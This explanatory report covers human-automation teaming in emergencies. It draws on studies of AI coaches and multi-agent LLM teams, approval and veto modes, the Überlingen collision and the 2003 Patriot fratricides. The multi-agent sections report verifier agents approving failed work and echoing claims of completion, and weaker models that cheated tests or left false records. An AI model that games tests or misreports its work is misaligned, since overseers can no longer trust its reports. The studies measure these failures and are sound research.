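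*Socratic* (2025) reports a clearer benefit from an AI coach that learned how teams behave from human data and interrupted them during the task. In its flood-rescue game, coached teams averaged 6.1 points and uncoached teams 5.3, even after the researchers deducted points for the time spent on interruptions. The coach interrupted an average of only 2.3 times per game. Its model of the team had a 58 per cent success rate at reproducing intended behaviour in that game, so useful advice may not require a very accurate model. However, a game with a fixed penalty for each interruption is a less demanding test than a fire, where one badly timed message can distract a medic from a casualty.

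### Agents that pass work to one another

Language-model agents can hold much freer conversations than the synthetic pilot could. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *TeamBench*, tested whether the information in those conversations gets used. They split each task among three agents and enforced the split with access permissions:

- The planner reads the full requirements but cannot change any files.
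- The executor does the work but sees only a short brief and whatever the planner sends.
- The verifier reads the requirements and the executor's evidence, then passes or fails the result.

Most tasks involved software or data. A few reconstructed real computer incidents from published reviews, but nothing was unfolding while the agents worked.

Much of the information was lost between the first two roles, the planner and the executor. In 792 runs, the planners' messages contained on average 79 per cent of the critical terms in the requirements, but the executors' commands and outputs contained only 24 per cent. An executor can follow an instruction without repeating its wording, so the true loss is probably smaller. Even so, a planner that had sent a message had little evidence that the executor would act on it.

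The verifiers approved 49.4 per cent of the submissions that an automatic grader had failed, counting only runs in which the verifier gave a verdict. If missing verdicts count as failures to approve, the rate is 22.3 per cent. Verifiers wrongly rejected good work less than 19 per cent of the time, so they were more likely to approve bad work than to reject good work. Kim and colleagues examined 384 of these false approvals and found verifiers that never looked at the evidence, repeated the executor's claim to have finished, or started rewriting the work themselves. In a related experiment with the same model in every role, teams scored 5.5 points higher on average without a verifier.

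The headline rate comes from the three small commercial models in that experiment, whose rates ranged from 36 per cent for GPT-5.4 Mini to 77 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash, so it is not an estimate for every AI verifier. The experiment does show that adding a second agent to check the first can give a team false assurance. During an incident, the team would then record the task as completed in its common picture.

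### When people do the checking

The same study put eighteen people into these roles over 40 sessions. They worked alone with full access, as the verifier for an AI planner and executor (the hybrid condition), or in all-human teams of three.

| Measure | Solo | Hybrid | All-human team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 12 | 17 | 11 |
| Median duration | 11 minutes | 3 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Median recorded actions | 6 | 2 | 39 |
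| Sessions declared a pass | Not recorded | 16 | 11 |
| Mean share of checks passed | 80% | 79% | 60% |
| Sessions passing every check | 1 | 4 | 0 |

In the hybrid sessions, people typically approved the agents' work within minutes and did little else. This raises a concern about approval mode, which offers no protection if the person approves work without checking it.

The all-human teams put in far more effort, but their verifiers also approved everything. In 32 surveys about what had most affected the outcome, team members chose time pressure 17 times, missing information 14 times and missed verification only four times. Kim and colleagues contrast this with the agents' high rate of false approvals. But the participants' opinions are poor evidence that people verify better than agents, because regrading showed that people also approved failed work.

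The table also cannot show that three people do worse than one person with two agents, because the conditions covered different tasks and the all-human teams mostly had hard ones. The regrading could not fully reproduce one software test, so the number of complete passes may be too low. At least nine of the hybrid sessions lasted less than five minutes, the minimum the researchers' rules set for comparing outcomes. The sample was tiny, and the tasks were office-style work with no casualties and no commander.

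### Noticing what nobody has mentioned

Stronger models still have trouble with the first step of the cycle. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models in small teams of AI agents and scripted teammates. They scored each model only on tasks it could solve alone when given all the facts, so that a failure would reflect its teamwork. In one set of tests, a teammate had the deciding fact but didn't know it mattered. The flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed 88 per cent of these tests, compared with 30 per cent for models with publicly released weights.

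The flagship models did less well when something needed doing and nobody had asked, scoring 73 per cent. In one case, a colleague's surgery list put a patient with a latex allergy fourth, although he should have gone first under the unit's rule. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the list and got him moved, while GPT-6 Astra never opened it. In a closer study of six models, the model had not noticed the need in 88 of 91 failures. When the models did notice, they acted in 73 of 76 runs. Three of the models took the initiative in 92 per cent of runs on quiet days but 72 per cent on busy ones, which is discouraging for emergencies.

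The flagship models also did worse when they took over from a weaker model that had cheated or left a false record. Their pass rate was 81 per cent, compared with 97 per cent when they started the same tasks themselves. Sometimes they pointed out the bad work but left it in place. Showing the new model what its predecessor had changed almost always led it to repair an altered test, but helped much less with code written to fool a test. A dispatch service that switches models during a fire could have the same problem if the incident log contains a false entry.

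Wu and colleagues tested the models without human teammates, so the results are some evidence of how the models behave, but not of whether a tired commander would read a warning from one.

### Private conversations with an AI

Each member of a team can also have a separate AI assistant, so that part of the team's thinking happens where the others can't see it. *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI* (Sankaran and Banerjee, 2026) describes this happening in a 100-minute exercise at Microsoft. Twelve applied AI researchers, in three teams of four, had to produce a research paper using tools such as Claude and ChatGPT.

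All three teams had trouble keeping up with what the tools produced and combining work from separate sessions. One participant wrote, "AI is a multiplier for personal work, not team work." In one team, Claude drafted a summary with so many unexplained acronyms that teammates struggled to follow it. Another team reported waiting idly while others picked a dataset. One team stopped using AI to design its experiment. Participants wanted to share sessions and work through the stages together, and nobody asked for a stronger model.

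Observers logged 33 interactions with the AI. They recorded one output as accepted, five as modified and none as rejected, and recorded no decision for the other 27. The missing records are consistent with people deciding privately, but Sankaran and Banerjee acknowledge that the observers may have been overloaded. They do not show that the teams used those 27 outputs without checking them.

The paper's full title also claims that the research "didn't" work, but nobody independently scored its quality. No comparison group worked to the same deadline without AI, so the exercise cannot separate the effect of the tools from that of haste or unclear roles. Sankaran and Banerjee propose seven untested hypotheses, including that shared context and team-wide checkpoints would help.

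The mechanism is still plausible at an incident. If the commander asks one assistant which chemicals are in bay four while a crew leader asks another for the safest way in, the two answers may rest on different assumptions about where the fire is. Other crews can overhear such a mismatch on the radio, but not in two private chats.

### Coordinating without speech

Sometimes team members cannot talk and have to infer each other's plans from their actions. Sheng and Paleja (2026) studied this in *Beyond Partner Diversity* using Overcooked-AI, a cooking game in which players prepare and pass ingredients. Ten pairs of people each played with one machine teammate under rules that prohibited speech. The machine was a learned game-playing policy, not a language model.

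During training, Sheng and Paleja's method rewards the machine for actions that make a teammate more likely to follow up usefully within the next few moves. A second stage rewards it for steering play towards patterns that earned practice teams high scores. In the layout that forced players to depend on one another, teams with this machine averaged 479.1 points, compared with 435.1 and 423.0 for teams with machines trained by two other methods. In the other two layouts, three-member teams with this machine had no significant advantage.

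The result suggests that a machine can learn to make its teammates' next move easier without sending a message. No team was allowed to speak, so the result cannot show how much being unable to speak hurt the teams. The game also advanced only after every player had chosen a move, so a slow decision did no harm. If a drone flew towards the next bay as a hint to the crew, a live incident would not pause while they decided what to do, and they might not take the hint. Even in the game, players trusted the machines less than they trusted their human teammates.

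## Who should decide when a person and an automated system disagree?

A team can share information well and still disagree about what to do. At the warehouse, the door controller may be about to shut a door that the commander wants open. If nobody has decided beforehand which of them has the final say, she has to work that out while the fire spreads.

Designers can divide the authority for an action in four basic ways:

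| Arrangement | What the machine does | What the person must do, and by when | What silence means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Recommends an action | Choose an action and carry it out while it can still work | Nothing happens |
| Approval mode | Prepares the action and waits | Agree while the action can still work | Nothing happens |
| Veto mode | Announces the action and starts a countdown | Stop the action before the countdown ends | The action goes ahead |
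| Acting alone | Acts as soon as it detects the right conditions | Set any limits before the incident | Nothing, because the machine isn't waiting for an answer |

A commander who doesn't reply may agree, may be busy or may never have seen the message. Approval mode treats all three cases as a refusal, while veto mode treats them as consent. The choice between them therefore depends on whether wrongly acting or wrongly holding back would do more harm. Veto mode is reasonable for a drone that flies home when its battery runs low, but it would be reckless for a system that puts out fires by flooding a bay with carbon dioxide, which suffocates anyone inside.

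Letting an automated system act alone makes sense when the person may be unable to respond. Some US Air Force fighters carry a system that takes over the controls when it detects that the aircraft is about to hit the ground. A pilot who has blacked out cannot approve or veto the takeover, and a conscious pilot would rarely have a good reason to stay on that course. According to the National Academies committee, the system has saved lives, although it may also make pilots complacent.

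### How much time is left for judgement

Suppose the fire in bay four will spread to bay five in 60 seconds unless the steel door between them closes. The detectors take 20 seconds to detect the danger, and the door takes 15 seconds to close. An order from the commander takes 10 seconds to reach the door controller because it goes through the control room.

time for judgement = 60 − 20 − 15 − 10 = 15 seconds

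The alert appears on her tablet at second 20, so she has to decide by second 35. Her order then arrives at second 45 and the door is shut at second 60.

In approval mode, suppose she spends the first 12 seconds finishing a radio call and another eight reading the alert. She approves at second 40, the controller receives the order at second 50, and the door shuts at second 65, five seconds after the fire has gone through. The incident log will show that a person approved the action, although her approval came too late to help.

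Veto mode gives her the same 15 seconds, provided the controller waits until second 45 to start closing the door. If she knows that a crew still needs the doorway and again takes 20 seconds, her veto arrives five seconds after the door starts closing. A veto that late may be good enough for a door that can reverse, but it wouldn't be for a missile.

If the installer had set the countdown to 10 seconds, the door would start to close at second 30. A veto takes 10 seconds to arrive, so the commander would have to send it at second 20, the moment the alert appears. She would have no time to judge whether the door should close, and so no real veto, even though the manual could truthfully state that she can stop the door.

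A longer countdown helps only up to second 45, after which the door closes too late to hold back the fire. A stop button beside the door would help more, because it removes the 10-second relay and leaves 25 seconds for judgement, but the crew leader who presses it may know less about the rest of the building. The time budget also assumes that the person has nothing else to do, and a supervisor who has just turned to a drone that needs 40 seconds of attention will miss the whole window.

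### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, an air traffic controller and an automated system in the cockpit gave opposite instructions to the crew of an airliner over southern Germany. The crew of a second aircraft followed the instructions from their own system, and the two aircraft collided near Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident investigators, reconstructs the last minute almost second by second. FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a summary by the American aviation regulator, identifies the aircraft as Bashkirian Airlines Flight 2937, a Tupolev carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona, and DHL Flight 611, a Boeing cargo aircraft with two pilots.

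The machine was the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which follows fixed rules rather than a learned model. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and calculates how soon each will reach its closest point. At the height of these flights, it warns the crew of traffic about 48 seconds before that point and commands a climb or a descent about 35 seconds before it. When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. TCAS doesn't fly the aircraft, so the pilot has to switch off the autopilot and begin the manoeuvre within five seconds.

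Air traffic control in Zurich was responsible for both flights. Two controllers were on the night shift, but one had gone to rest, a practice managers had tolerated for years. The other was working at two screens with two radio frequencies. Maintenance work had put the radar in a fallback mode without its visual warning of converging aircraft, and he did not know the warning was missing. The main telephone system was off too. When a delayed Airbus needed guidance to Friedrichshafen airport, he spent time trying to phone the airport on a faulty backup line. Meanwhile, the Tupolev and the Boeing were approaching each other at right angles, both at 36,000 feet.

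Controllers in Karlsruhe received an automatic alert about two minutes before the collision, but they had no authority over the aircraft. They tried eleven times to phone the responsible controller in Zurich and couldn't reach him. They did not warn the crews by radio because the rules required them to coordinate with him first. The BFU defends their decision on the grounds that a broadcast on the emergency frequency would have added to the confusion and the crews may not have been listening to it.

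| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The Zurich controller starts to tell the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet, about a minute too late to keep the required distance |
| 21:34:56 | As the Tupolev starts down, TCAS commands its crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his order, and the Tupolev's captain acknowledges it |
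| 21:35:10 | TCAS commands the Boeing's crew to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew report a "TCAS descent", but the controller doesn't hear them |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS commands the Tupolev's crew to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

In the Tupolev's cockpit, a copilot with no official duties on that flight pointed out that TCAS was commanding a climb. The captain, an instructor supervising the pilot at the controls, answered, "He is guiding us down." The copilot asked, "Descend?" He mentioned the climb command again eight seconds before the collision, but nobody responded.

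The captain had some grounds for following the controller, who had spoken first, sounded urgent and repeated himself. The Tupolev's manual described correctly following controllers' instructions as one of the most important means of avoiding a collision and TCAS as an additional instrument, but it also prohibited any manoeuvre opposite to a TCAS command. The crew had learned about TCAS in class and in an aircraft on the ground, but had never practised with it in a simulator. BFU suggests that the captain may have had reservations about TCAS or may not have known that the other crew would normally get the opposite command. It assumes that the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not already told them to descend.

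The controller didn't know about the disagreement. He saw the Tupolev going down, thought he had solved the problem and turned back to the Airbus. The Airbus's next call overlapped with the Boeing's report, and his radar screen did not show the Boeing's descent clearly until eight seconds before the collision.

The version of TCAS on both aircraft could reverse its commands if a crew did the opposite of what it commanded, but only once the aircraft's heights differed by more than 100 feet in the new direction. The two aircraft descended at almost the same rate, and eight seconds before the collision their heights still differed by less than 100 feet, so the conditions for a reversal never arose. The BFU found no sign of a malfunction in either unit.

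This was both a coordination failure, because the crews carried out incompatible manoeuvres, and a command failure, because the rules left the captain with two contradictory authorities. The BFU lists the contradictory rules among the causes, along with the late instruction, the Tupolev's descent against the TCAS command and the staffing in Zurich.

### A rule of precedence and its weak point

Either order would probably have saved both aircraft if it had been the only one:

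| | Boeing follows TCAS and descends | Boeing ignores TCAS and stays level |
|---|---|---|
| **Tupolev follows TCAS and climbs** | They separate | They separate |
| **Tupolev follows the controller and descends** | They collide | They separate |

BFU confirms the bottom right-hand case, stating that the controller's instruction would still have averted the collision without the TCAS commands. The captain therefore needed to know which order the other crew would follow, rather than whose judgement was better in general. He could not find out in time what the other crew would do.

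A rule of precedence settles in advance who decides. In October 2002, BFU recommended that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, require pilots to obey a TCAS command whether a contrary instruction comes before, during or after it. In 2004 it also recommended that pilots never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to a command. It made an exception only where obeying would endanger the aircraft. At the time of the collision, ICAO's procedures had left pilots their "best judgement and full authority" in choosing how to resolve a conflict.

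There are good reasons to give TCAS the final say in the last half-minute before a possible collision. It coordinates with the other aircraft and gives its commands directly to the pilot. Looking out of the window is no substitute at night when two aircraft are closing at about 710 knots, because a pilot can hardly judge their relative height until the last few seconds.

But the rule works only if everyone follows it. If only one crew obeys, that crew can be in as much danger as if it had disobeyed, as happened to the Boeing's pilots. The rule also didn't stop crews from changing their minds. Squawk7777 (2013), a contributor to a pilots' forum, reposted a news summary of a Swiss investigation into a near-collision close to Bern in 2011. One crew followed the TCAS commands at first, then went back to the controller's instructions. The aircraft passed within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical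 miles horizontally of each other. The post is brief and second-hand, and it doesn't explain why the crew switched.

Controllers also have to know when TCAS takes precedence. ICAO already required them to stop redirecting an aircraft once its pilot had reported a TCAS manoeuvre. At Überlingen, that report came 23 seconds after the TCAS command and the controller missed it, so he did not know that authority had passed to the system. BFU therefore recommended that ICAO start developing a way to send TCAS commands to controllers automatically.

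This precedent has limits. TCAS chooses between climbing and descending, and the units on both aircraft calculate by compatible rules. At the warehouse, the door controller and the dispatch agent don't coordinate, so a rule that machines outrank people would still leave the tanker outside a closed door. The team would also need to rank the machines, as aviation does. The Tupolev's manual, for example, ranked warnings of approaching ground above TCAS.

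### Do levels of automation help?

Advice, approval, veto and acting alone are steps on a scale of levels of automation. Such scales date from the 1970s, and engineers use them to specify how much a machine may do by itself.

The National Academies committee summarises a long dispute about scales of automation. Critics, including the researchers Dekker and Woods, consider the scales unscientific and of little use. They also object that the scales fix the division of work in advance and treat people and machines as interchangeable, as if a task could move from one to the other without changing anything else. In practice, when a machine takes over a person's task, that person has to watch the machine.

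The human-factors engineers David Kaber and Mica Endsley reply that the level of automation can change during a task, so using a scale need not fix it in advance. They also argue that the scales give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning and let designers predict how automation will affect awareness, workload and performance. Experiments offer some support for their view. In a 2004 study, Kaber and Endsley found that the level of automation mainly affected people's situation awareness, while the share of time under automatic control mainly affected their workload. Designers can use that distinction to try to lower workload without reducing awareness.

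The committee largely sides with the defenders, though its account draws heavily on Endsley's own research. The defence is convincing for one person's attention to one machine but less so for a team. Both cockpits at Überlingen had TCAS at the same level of automation, but only one crew obeyed it. The warehouse door is in veto mode whether the commander has 15 seconds to object or none. A specification that gives only the level leaves out the time available, the route the order takes and the other orders that may arrive, and these can determine whether the person has any control.

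### Accepting bad advice and ignoring good warnings

An operator can follow a machine that is wrong, which is automation bias, or make the opposite error and ignore one that is right, as the Tupolev's captain did. Correcting one error can easily make the other worse. People trained to question the machine may avoid following a bad recommendation, but they may also lose the five seconds in which they should have obeyed a good one.

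Research reviewed by a National Academies committee found that more automation improves results while all goes well, but people come to depend on it and do worse when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that a taller tree falls harder. The better the automation performs, the less likely its supervisors are to know enough to take over. Intermediate levels of automation leave people better informed than full automation does, but generally not well enough to solve this problem.

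Two experiments described earlier show people making the first error, accepting a system's mistakes, when they could veto or approve its work. Participants in Rebensky and colleagues' experiment left more wrong labels uncorrected at the veto level than at any other. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people checking AI agents' work approved nearly all of it, whether or not it was flawed. Neither experiment tested emergency professionals in situations where delay could lead to deaths.

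The NASA-led wildfire study was more realistic because it used certified pilots, but they received only correct prompts, so their readiness to act on them doesn't show whether they trusted the system sensibly or had automation bias. To tell the two apart, an experiment has to include wrong advice that people should reject. It can also measure how often people wrongly reject correct warnings if they have some reason to doubt them, such as a controller contradicting the warnings aloud.

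A screen that people can't read quickly enough may lead them either to trust an automated system too much or to ignore it. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, work through an invented case in which an AI system recommends a new landing order to an air traffic controller. If the controller can't understand the recommendation in time, he may follow it anyway. If this happens repeatedly, he may stop looking at the recommendations. The paper contains no experiment, but it makes the practical suggestion that employers monitor operators for unusual patterns of acceptance, since an operator who accepts all or none of the recommendations is no longer checking them.

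### Fixed rules, judgement or switching

Judging each disagreement case by case is appealing because neither the person nor the machine is always right, but those judgements must be highly accurate to do better than always following whichever is right more often. Suppose that in 100 yes-or-no decisions the machine would be right 95 times and the commander 80 times, and that their mistakes are independent. They would disagree in 23 cases. The machine would be right in 19 of them (95 per cent of the commander's 20 mistakes) and the commander in four (80 per cent of the machine's five).

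A team that always followed the machine would therefore be wrong in four of the 23 disagreements. The commander would do better by judging each case herself only if she was right in at least 20, with 15 seconds for each decision. She might well manage that if she had several minutes and a second source of information, such as a crew that can look behind the door. This comparison also treats all mistakes as equally bad. If shutting a door on a crew is far worse than letting smoke through, she should overrule the machine more often than its accuracy alone suggests.

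Deciding in advance whether the person or the machine prevails saves time and lets everyone predict what the others will do. But if the machine has precedence, its decision stands even when it is wrong, which is the risk with weapons such as Patriot missile batteries in automatic mode. Machine precedence is hardest to justify when a learned model is used outside the conditions of its training, because its measured accuracy may no longer apply and its output may look just as confident. It also doesn't help when the machine gives no answer, as when a model hosted by an outside company refuses a responder's request.

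The alternative is to switch authority according to the situation. The National Academies committee distinguishes adaptive automation, in which the system changes the level of automation, from adaptable automation, in which the operator changes it. A 2021 review by Calhoun, which the committee cites, found that adaptable automation generally did better on workload, performance and user preference, though the research base was small. Operators can prepare for a change they make themselves, but in the worst moments they may be too busy to make it. An automatic switch can catch them unprepared. Engineers who turn off automatic failover, which moves work to a spare system, face the same choice during an outage.

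BFU's rule for TCAS combines switching with fixed precedence. The air traffic controller has authority until TCAS issues a command, and regains it when the conflict is over. Of the three approaches, this one has the strongest case in emergencies that unfold in seconds, provided that the machine has better information than the person and everyone affected knows that authority has switched. At the warehouse, the commander could keep authority over the doors until smoke reached a set density, after which the door controller would close them unless a crew member pressed the button beside the door. An alarm at each door and on the commander's tablet would have to announce the change, because a crew that still believed the commander was holding the door open might walk the wrong way.

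## Why did Patriot missile batteries shoot down allied aircraft in 2003?

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that can launch missiles either when an operator approves or automatically unless an operator vetoes. In 2003, its batteries classified objects using fixed rules, with no learned model. During the invasion of Iraq that year, they shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Between those two losses, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to it.

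The Patriot batteries weren't supposed to be shooting at aircraft. Their job in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles, according to a short published summary of a classified report by the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. No Iraqi aircraft flew during the war, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. Even so, a ban on engaging aircraft probably wouldn't have saved either jet, because the batteries' screens showed both as missiles.

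### From a radar echo to a launch

When the radar picks up an object, the software opens a track and compares the object's behaviour with stored descriptions of known threats. The description of an anti-radiation missile covered its flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry. The crew's screens then show a symbol for a friend, a foe, an unknown object or a type of missile.

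Two soldiers watch a Patriot battery's screens side by side in a cabin on the back of a truck. Riggs (2004) describes their work in *Blue On Blue*, drawing on his time as a television reporter with a Patriot battalion. An assistant selects a track to start identifying it, and the tactical control officer in the next seat has to judge quickly what to do. They can open another display that shows whether the object is moving as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft. The battery reports to a battalion command post, which receives tracks from several batteries and gives them orders. During the invasion, a battalion could launch without asking anyone higher up.

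In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the crew must approve each launch, whereas in automatic mode the system fires unless the crew vetoes it. In both modes, the crew can abort a missile in flight. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where its users could accept a very high risk of mistakes. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. His early studies suggested that the software was too brittle to run automatically against aircraft, and the Army told crews in its first guidance not to use that mode.

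The Army switched Patriot to automatic mode in 1991, when Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles that left too little time for people to approve each step. In 2003, crews again used automatic mode against ballistic missiles while operators monitored it, according to *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005).

### The Tornado

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The missile hit it at 23:48 GMT on 22 March, which the RAF also gives as 02:48 local time on 23 March, so accounts that use either date are correct.

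As the aircraft began its descent, its flight path matched the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The system queried the aircraft by IFF and got no reply. The crew fired, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the Patriot crew had acted in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

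The Ministry of Defence says that the crew had about one minute to decide, and that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of how the Army handled the human side of the system, puts the time at less than 10 seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments. The ministry's is better supported because it comes from an inquiry into this event, whereas Hawley mentions his in passing. A crew can check a track's speed in a minute but may not be able to in 10 seconds.

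The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit did not show. A reply in Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, would have prevented the launch. Coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, which is unencrypted, but the Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for it. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although they would have made no difference if the transponder had lost all power.

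Higher command had a much wider view of the airspace than the battery. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought that a fuller picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly, even without IFF.

But commanders and planners had made mistakes too. The Tornado followed the published speeds and heights for its return, but whoever wrote them had not considered where the Patriots were or where their missiles might fly. A procedure existed for aircraft with a failed IFF, but the Tornado's crew could follow it only if they knew theirs had failed.

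### The F-16

On Monday 24 March, about 30 miles south of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, a Central Command spokesman told Fox News. This was one or two days after the loss of the Tornado, which accounts date differently.

It is unclear how the battery's software had classified the F-16, how close the battery was to firing or what its command post knew. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) claimed, without naming a source, that the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the battery on automatic. That may be a garbled account of the strike that followed. Riggs, who witnessed the strike, said everyone there mistook it for an Iraqi mortar attack, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database.

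The pilot's mistake was similar to the one that destroyed the Tornado. According to the Defense Science Board, the pilot attacked the battery believing it was an enemy missile system. Other pilots had also found Patriot radars locked on to them. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other* quotes the defence analyst Benjamin Lambeth, who reports that some took evasive action and made frantic calls to airborne radar controllers to get the battery to break its lock. A pilot who feared a launch within seconds therefore had to rely on the controllers to get the mistake corrected.

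### The F/A-18

Official accounts date the loss of the F/A-18 to 2 April. Aviation Safety Network's user-edited entry, *Accident McDonnell Douglas F/A-18C Hornet 164974, Thursday 3 April 2003*, gives 00:45 local time on 3 April. That was still 2 April in GMT, which probably explains the difference.

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders kept batteries in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, according to Hawley. The batteries could not fire until somebody ordered the launchers to ready, which was meant to give commanders time to check again before firing.

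Lieutenant Nathan White was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk with another F/A-18 when a battery reported an Iraqi missile near Karbala. The command post marked it as a missile track, according to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), which drew on Central Command's findings. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front reported a missile heading for its position. The matching reports made everyone more confident that the track was a missile. The command post gave an order, and two missiles launched.

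The Post describes the command post's order as an order to launch. In Hawley's account, the tactical director there wanted only to prepare the launchers, and had forgotten or did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode. As soon as a launcher was ready, the system fired. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, NBC News Clone's rewritten copy of a news report, quotes Central Command's finding that "proper procedures for obtaining launch status were violated", which fits Hawley's account better. The director apparently believed that the launch still needed approval, but the system was in veto mode, meaning it would fire unless someone stopped it, and the order to ready the launchers removed the only thing preventing it from firing.

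Unnamed Army sources told Riggs that the crew had only seconds before the supposed missile was due to hit them, and that the Patriots were in the air before anyone could check the track's speed. White saw the launches and tried to turn away, but the missiles reached him in less than 10 seconds, according to his father. The command post had about the same time to recognise the mistake and abort. An Army board later recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not doing so, a recommendation Hawley attributes to hindsight. Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

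What the radars detected also remains uncertain. Central Command concluded that the batteries had mistaken the aircraft for a missile. Hawley believes electromagnetic interference created a false track. In his account, one of the Patriot missiles switched on its seeker, found no ballistic missile and homed in on the F/A-18 instead. If he is right, a better way to tell aircraft from missiles would not have prevented the launch, and a working transponder might not have either. Riggs reports that none of the battalion's data recorders were working, so investigators had little chance of settling the question.

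The battalion already knew about false tracks. Before the invasion, Riggs was in its operations centre when the screens showed a ballistic missile, and an employee of Raytheon, the manufacturer, ran in and shouted at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. An internal Army report found that a battery in Jordan had also seen false tracks, but nobody had told the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

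On the night White died, the screens of a battery about 100 miles to the south also showed the other F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. According to Riggs's sources, the battery's officers had orders to launch. They had more time because they were further from the front, so they checked the flight data and held fire.

### Why a low error rate was still dangerous

American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the war. Nine were against ballistic missiles and two destroyed friendly aircraft. Hawley's 2007 report calculated that 18 per cent of the engagements were therefore fratricides, the military's term for attacks on its own side. The Defense Science Board compared the nine missile engagements with some 41,000 coalition sorties over 30 days. Measured against those sorties, Patriots shot down one friendly flight in 20,500. The rates differ so much because nearly everything in the sky was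 friendly, by a ratio the board rounds to 4,000 to one.

In a hypothetical calculation, the software correctly identifies all nine missiles and misreads a small share of the 41,000 friendly flights as missiles:

| Friendly flights misread | False missile symbols | Real missiles | Share of missile symbols that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 9 | 31% |
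| 1 in 100,000 | 0.41 | 9 | 4% |

Even if the software mistakes only one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile, four out of five missile symbols are really friendly aircraft when the enemy fires only nine missiles. If the enemy had fired 900, the same error rate would have produced 41 false symbols out of 941, or about 4 per cent. A crew that always believed the symbol would therefore usually be wrong in a war with nine enemy missiles, but rarely in one with 900.

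Nobody knows the real error rate, because many flights never came near a Patriot, while others could have passed several of the roughly 60 batteries. The board estimates that there were millions of opportunities for a mistake. Crews also ignored some errors. The day after White's death, according to Riggs's sources, the battery that had shot him down had fifteen ballistic missiles on its screen at once. It had lost contact with its command post and had authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did not fire.

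### How the explanations fit each case

Investigators gave four main explanations, and they do not fit the two shootdowns equally well:

| Explanation | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Classification software | Rules meant to cover anti-radiation missiles from around the world also fitted a descending jet | The screens showed a ballistic missile, whether the radars had detected the aircraft or a false track |
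| Failed IFF | A Mode 4 reply would have prevented the launch | No established role |
| Isolated batteries | The battery had no data link to its battalion | The battery was in contact with a command post that shared its mistake |
| Trust in the system | The crew fired without waiting to see whether the track changed | The command post readied the launchers before anyone had checked the track's speed |

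All four explanations apply to the Tornado, and correcting any one of these problems might have saved the aircraft. The inquiry called for much narrower classification rules based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The Defense Science Board lists identification friend or foe (IFF) first among the failings. It reports that IFF Mode 4 performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. A friendly aircraft also can't identify itself if its IFF transponder fails, and Patriot's rules made this weakness worse by counting a missing reply as evidence of a missile.

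Isolation is a less convincing explanation for the F/A-18, since the battery, its neighbour and the command post were exchanging reports. But all three relied on Patriot radars and software, which could make the same error at the same time, so a second Patriot was a poor check on the first. Connecting Patriot batteries more closely to one another would therefore have done more to protect the Tornado than the F/A-18. Data from a different kind of sensor, such as a radar aircraft, could have exposed the mistake, but the board found that the links and software needed to combine tracks from different systems did not exist. It also found that a battery's closest connection was to its own battalion.

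### Did poor training make the system automatic?

Hawley argues that an automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew is "de facto" fully automated. The Pentagon required such weapons to remain under "positive human control", but in his experience the Army could satisfy this with little more than a person sitting at the console. People who can't tell when the software is wrong have no reason to stop it, so it fires as it would without them.

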